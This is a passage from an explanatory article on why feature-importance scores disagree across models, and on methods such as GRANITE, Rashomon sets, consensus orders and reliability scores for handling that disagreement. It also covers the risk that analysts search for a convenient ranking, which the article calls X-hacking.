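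No other score answers all of these questions either. In one simulation, inputs formed chains of three, and once all three were known, only the last helped predict the outcome. SAGE, which averages an input's contribution to accuracy over subsets of the other inputs, gave the first two high importance. MinShap, which takes the smallest contribution instead of the average, gave them none. But MinShap also gave zero importance to every input that mattered only through interactions.

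### Dividing the data until scores agree

A global score can also hide the fact that an input has different effects in different parts of the data. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, divide the data into regions in which different scores for the same model agree. Their example is the model

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4,$$

where $X_1$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. $X_4$ is normally distributed around the value of $X_3$ with variance 1.

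$X_1$ has an average effect of zero because $X_2$ reverses its direction half the time, but a score that includes interactions gives $X_1$ the full $3x_1x_2$. Splitting the data by $X_2$ removes this disagreement, because both scores then give an effect of $3x_1$ in one half and $-3x_1$ in the other.

The scores for $X_4$ disagree for another reason. The marginal score is $2x_4$, while the conditional score also includes the information $X_4$ provides about $X_3$. At $x_4 = 1$, the two scores are 2 and 2.76. Splitting by $X_3$ removes the difference because $X_3$ is then constant within each region.

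A linear model and a tree would agree on the ranking within the same regions. A linear model fitted to all the data gives $X_1$ a coefficient of zero and ranks $X_4$ first. In each of the four regions defined by $X_2$ and $X_3$, the function is a linear combination of two independent inputs, $X_1$ and $X_4$, which contribute variances of 9 and 4. A linear model and a deep enough tree would therefore both rank $X_1$ first in each region.

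GRANITE finds regions by growing a tree, choosing each split to reduce the disagreement as much as possible. On hourly bicycle rentals, three levels of splits left between 2% and 16% of the original disagreement on test data, depending on the model and the scores. The ranking also differed between regions. Outside the early morning, temperature mattered more than the year on non-working days but less on working days.

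Herbinger and colleagues say that the method works best when effects change abruptly, because a smooth change can require many regions. For example, an effect proportional to the product of temperature and floor area has no natural boundary at which to divide the data. Because the algorithm chooses regions for their agreement, that agreement isn't independent evidence that the scores are right.

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) changed the model instead, by training neural networks with a penalty for disagreement between two explanation methods. On California housing data, two methods not included in the penalty, one of them LIME, ranked 79% of pairs of inputs in the same order, up from 56%. On a separate electricity dataset, the training lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. They describe agreement as a sanity check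 that makes the choice of explainer matter less, but note that agreement alone doesn't make a model more interpretable.

### Reporting what many good models share

If several models predict about equally well, the analyst can report what they have in common instead of choosing one. Fisher and colleagues call a group of models a Rashomon set if it contains the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's error. An input's model class reliance is the range from its smallest to its largest permutation importance in this set, with importance expressed as a ratio of errors.

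For example, suppose an outcome equals an input with variance 1 plus noise with variance 1, and the data contain two copies of that input. Every model that gives weight $w$ to one copy and $1-w$ to the other predicts equally well. Shuffling the first copy multiplies the error by $1 + 2w^2$. If the weights can't be negative, this factor ranges from 1 to 3 for each copy, so one good model doesn't use the first copy and another doesn't use the second. Shuffling both copies together always triples the error, so every good model of this type depends on the pair.

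Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that estimates the risk of reoffending. They fitted flexible models to its published scores and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not its dominant factors. This conclusion relies on at least one of the well-performing models depending on those inputs as much as COMPAS does. The range also depends on the tolerance and the type of model, and nobody has a general way to compute it exactly for neural networks.

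Consensus orders apply the same idea to whole rankings. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) ranks one input above another only if every good model does, and otherwise leaves the pair unordered.

They illustrate this with five neural networks trained on a function in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ have identical roles. For one prediction, averaging the networks' SHAP values gives 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, and four of the five networks rank $x_2$ higher. But the fifth has the second-lowest error, so there is no good reason to dismiss its ranking. The consensus order does not rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ against each other. It places both above $x_3$, and $x_3$ above the irrelevant $x_4$.

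Laberge and colleagues can compute these orders for linear and additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests. A looser tolerance admits more models, so usually fewer pairs of inputs can be ordered. A strict tolerance would exclude the supplier's first linear model, whose R squared was far below the forest's, and that model's ranking would then not affect the order.

Caraker and colleagues use a statistical test instead of unanimity. The analyst trains at least five models with different random seeds and divides the average gap between two inputs' scores by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, the pair is marked unstable. They give a formula for the number of models to average, $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gap across models. If $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, the analyst needs 11 models.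 In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

For single predictions, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes a reliability score, the average rank correlation between the explanations of all pairs of models that make the same prediction:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\big(\varphi_i(x), \varphi_j(x)\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of models, $\varphi_i(x)$ the SHAP values from model $i$ and $\rho$ the rank correlation. The study treats a score above 0.7 as high and one below 0.5 as low. To test the score, it was computed from four of the five models and compared with the fifth. High-scoring explanations agreed with that model 89.2% of the time and low-scoring ones 34.1% of the time.

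The thresholds were chosen on the same datasets used to test them, so the figures may be worse elsewhere, and the study presents the score as a rule of thumb without formal guarantees. The score also depends on the mix of models. Six of the ten pairs consist of two tree ensembles. If those six correlations were 0.95 and the four with logistic regression were 0.35, the score would be 0.71, and the explanation would count as highly reliable even though the linear model disagreed with every tree ensemble.

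### What different uses require

A ranking can suggest where to look when debugging a model, for example when a case number ranks high, but it can't show how the model would respond to a particular change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for moderately rich types of model, methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and linear if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each model. The result covers tasks such as finding spurious inputs and telling people how to get a different decision.

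For example, the small tree for the six flats gives the area of flat E a SHAP value of €220, but enlarging the flat from 80 to 90 m² wouldn't change the predicted rent. Comparing the tree's predictions for the two areas shows this immediately. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly find that once the task is well defined, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than many complex scores. Some rankings remain useful despite the theorem, since a linear model's coefficients show exactly how its output responds to each input.

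An analyst who removes low-ranked inputs should refit the model after each removal and test groups of correlated inputs together. In the energy example with squared temperature included, dropping the number of rooms lowers R squared only from 0.77 to 0.75, but dropping area as well lowers it to 0.51.

A ranking is weak evidence in an audit for bias. Raskutti and colleagues show that common definitions of fairness correspond to different kinds of irrelevance. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as sex. Equalised odds requires independence among people with the same true outcome, and counterfactual fairness requires that changing the attribute would not change the prediction. If a model doesn't use sex, the permutation importance of sex is zero, but the model can still violate demographic parity through other inputs. An auditor can test demographic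 parity directly by comparing the predictions for men and women.

Caraker and colleagues point out that when retraining shifts credit between two correlated inputs, it can also change the conclusion of an audit that checks for stand-ins for a protected attribute. A developer can deceive the auditor too. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial cases that LIME and KernelSHAP use.

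Retraining can also change the reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan. Caraker and colleagues give the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Across retrained models, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half. Either reason can be accurate for the model that produced it, but an applicant who is told only "income" may assume the same reason would hold for any lender's model. A reason that covers both inputs, such as income being too low for the applicant's debts, would be more stable. If the applicant wants to know what to change, the lender should run the model on the changed application.

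Rankings give the least support to causal claims. Sarpong and Commey list misreadings that have appeared in published papers. One is that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the input's score. In the linear model of the flats, the area of flat E has a SHAP value of €200, but one more square metre adds €10 to the prediction. Another is that the higher-ranked input matters more for the underlying phenomenon. Only a causal model or a randomised experiment could support that claim.

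### Searching for a wanted ranking

If many good models give different rankings, an analyst can keep trying models until one gives the ranking they want. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result looks statistically significant. They adapted software that automatically builds and compares models, making it search for accurate models with a chosen explanation. For inputs whose importance could be manipulated, a guided search was on average three times as fast as trying models at random.

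Sharma and colleagues found that a dataset's vulnerability depends on how much information its inputs share. In the energy example, the linear model with squared temperature ranks residents above area, with standard-deviation scores of 1.5 and 1.4. Dropping the number of rooms lowers R squared by 0.02 but raises area's score to 2.2, because area then accounts for most of what the number of rooms contributed. An analyst could defend either model and choose the one with the more convenient ranking.

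A reader who sees only one ranking can't tell whether someone searched for it. Choosing the type of model, the score and the groups of inputs before seeing any ranking makes such a search harder. So does reporting every model tried, or the range of each input's importance across all the good models.

### Two views of disagreement

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, treat disagreement as useful information. Their software shows a random forest's decision rules beside the inputs' scores from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, so that experts can check contradictions against their knowledge of the field. For instance, an input may appear in many rules but score near zero because those rules affect few cases. Three specialists tested the software and found it useful for identifying influential inputs and avoiding too much trust in predictions, although the one without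 a background in explanation methods found it harder to connect the rules with the scores. The test was too small to show whether experts resolve contradictions correctly.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* takes nearly the opposite position. It rejects the idea that different models offer complementary views of the same data, arguing that complementary views would produce a more regular pattern than the sharp split between stable and unstable explanations in its reliability scores. When the score is below 0.5, it recommends treating no single model's explanation as definitive and suggests sending the case to a human reviewer.

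That argument is not convincing as a general rule. Curved effects and interactions matter more for some cases than for others, so they would also make disagreement uneven. In the energy example, the two models disagreed about temperature because the linear model was missing the effect of cooling, which the supplier could find and correct by investigating the disagreement. The recommendation makes more sense when a decision can't wait for such an investigation, or when the checks end in a tie, as they did for area and rooms.
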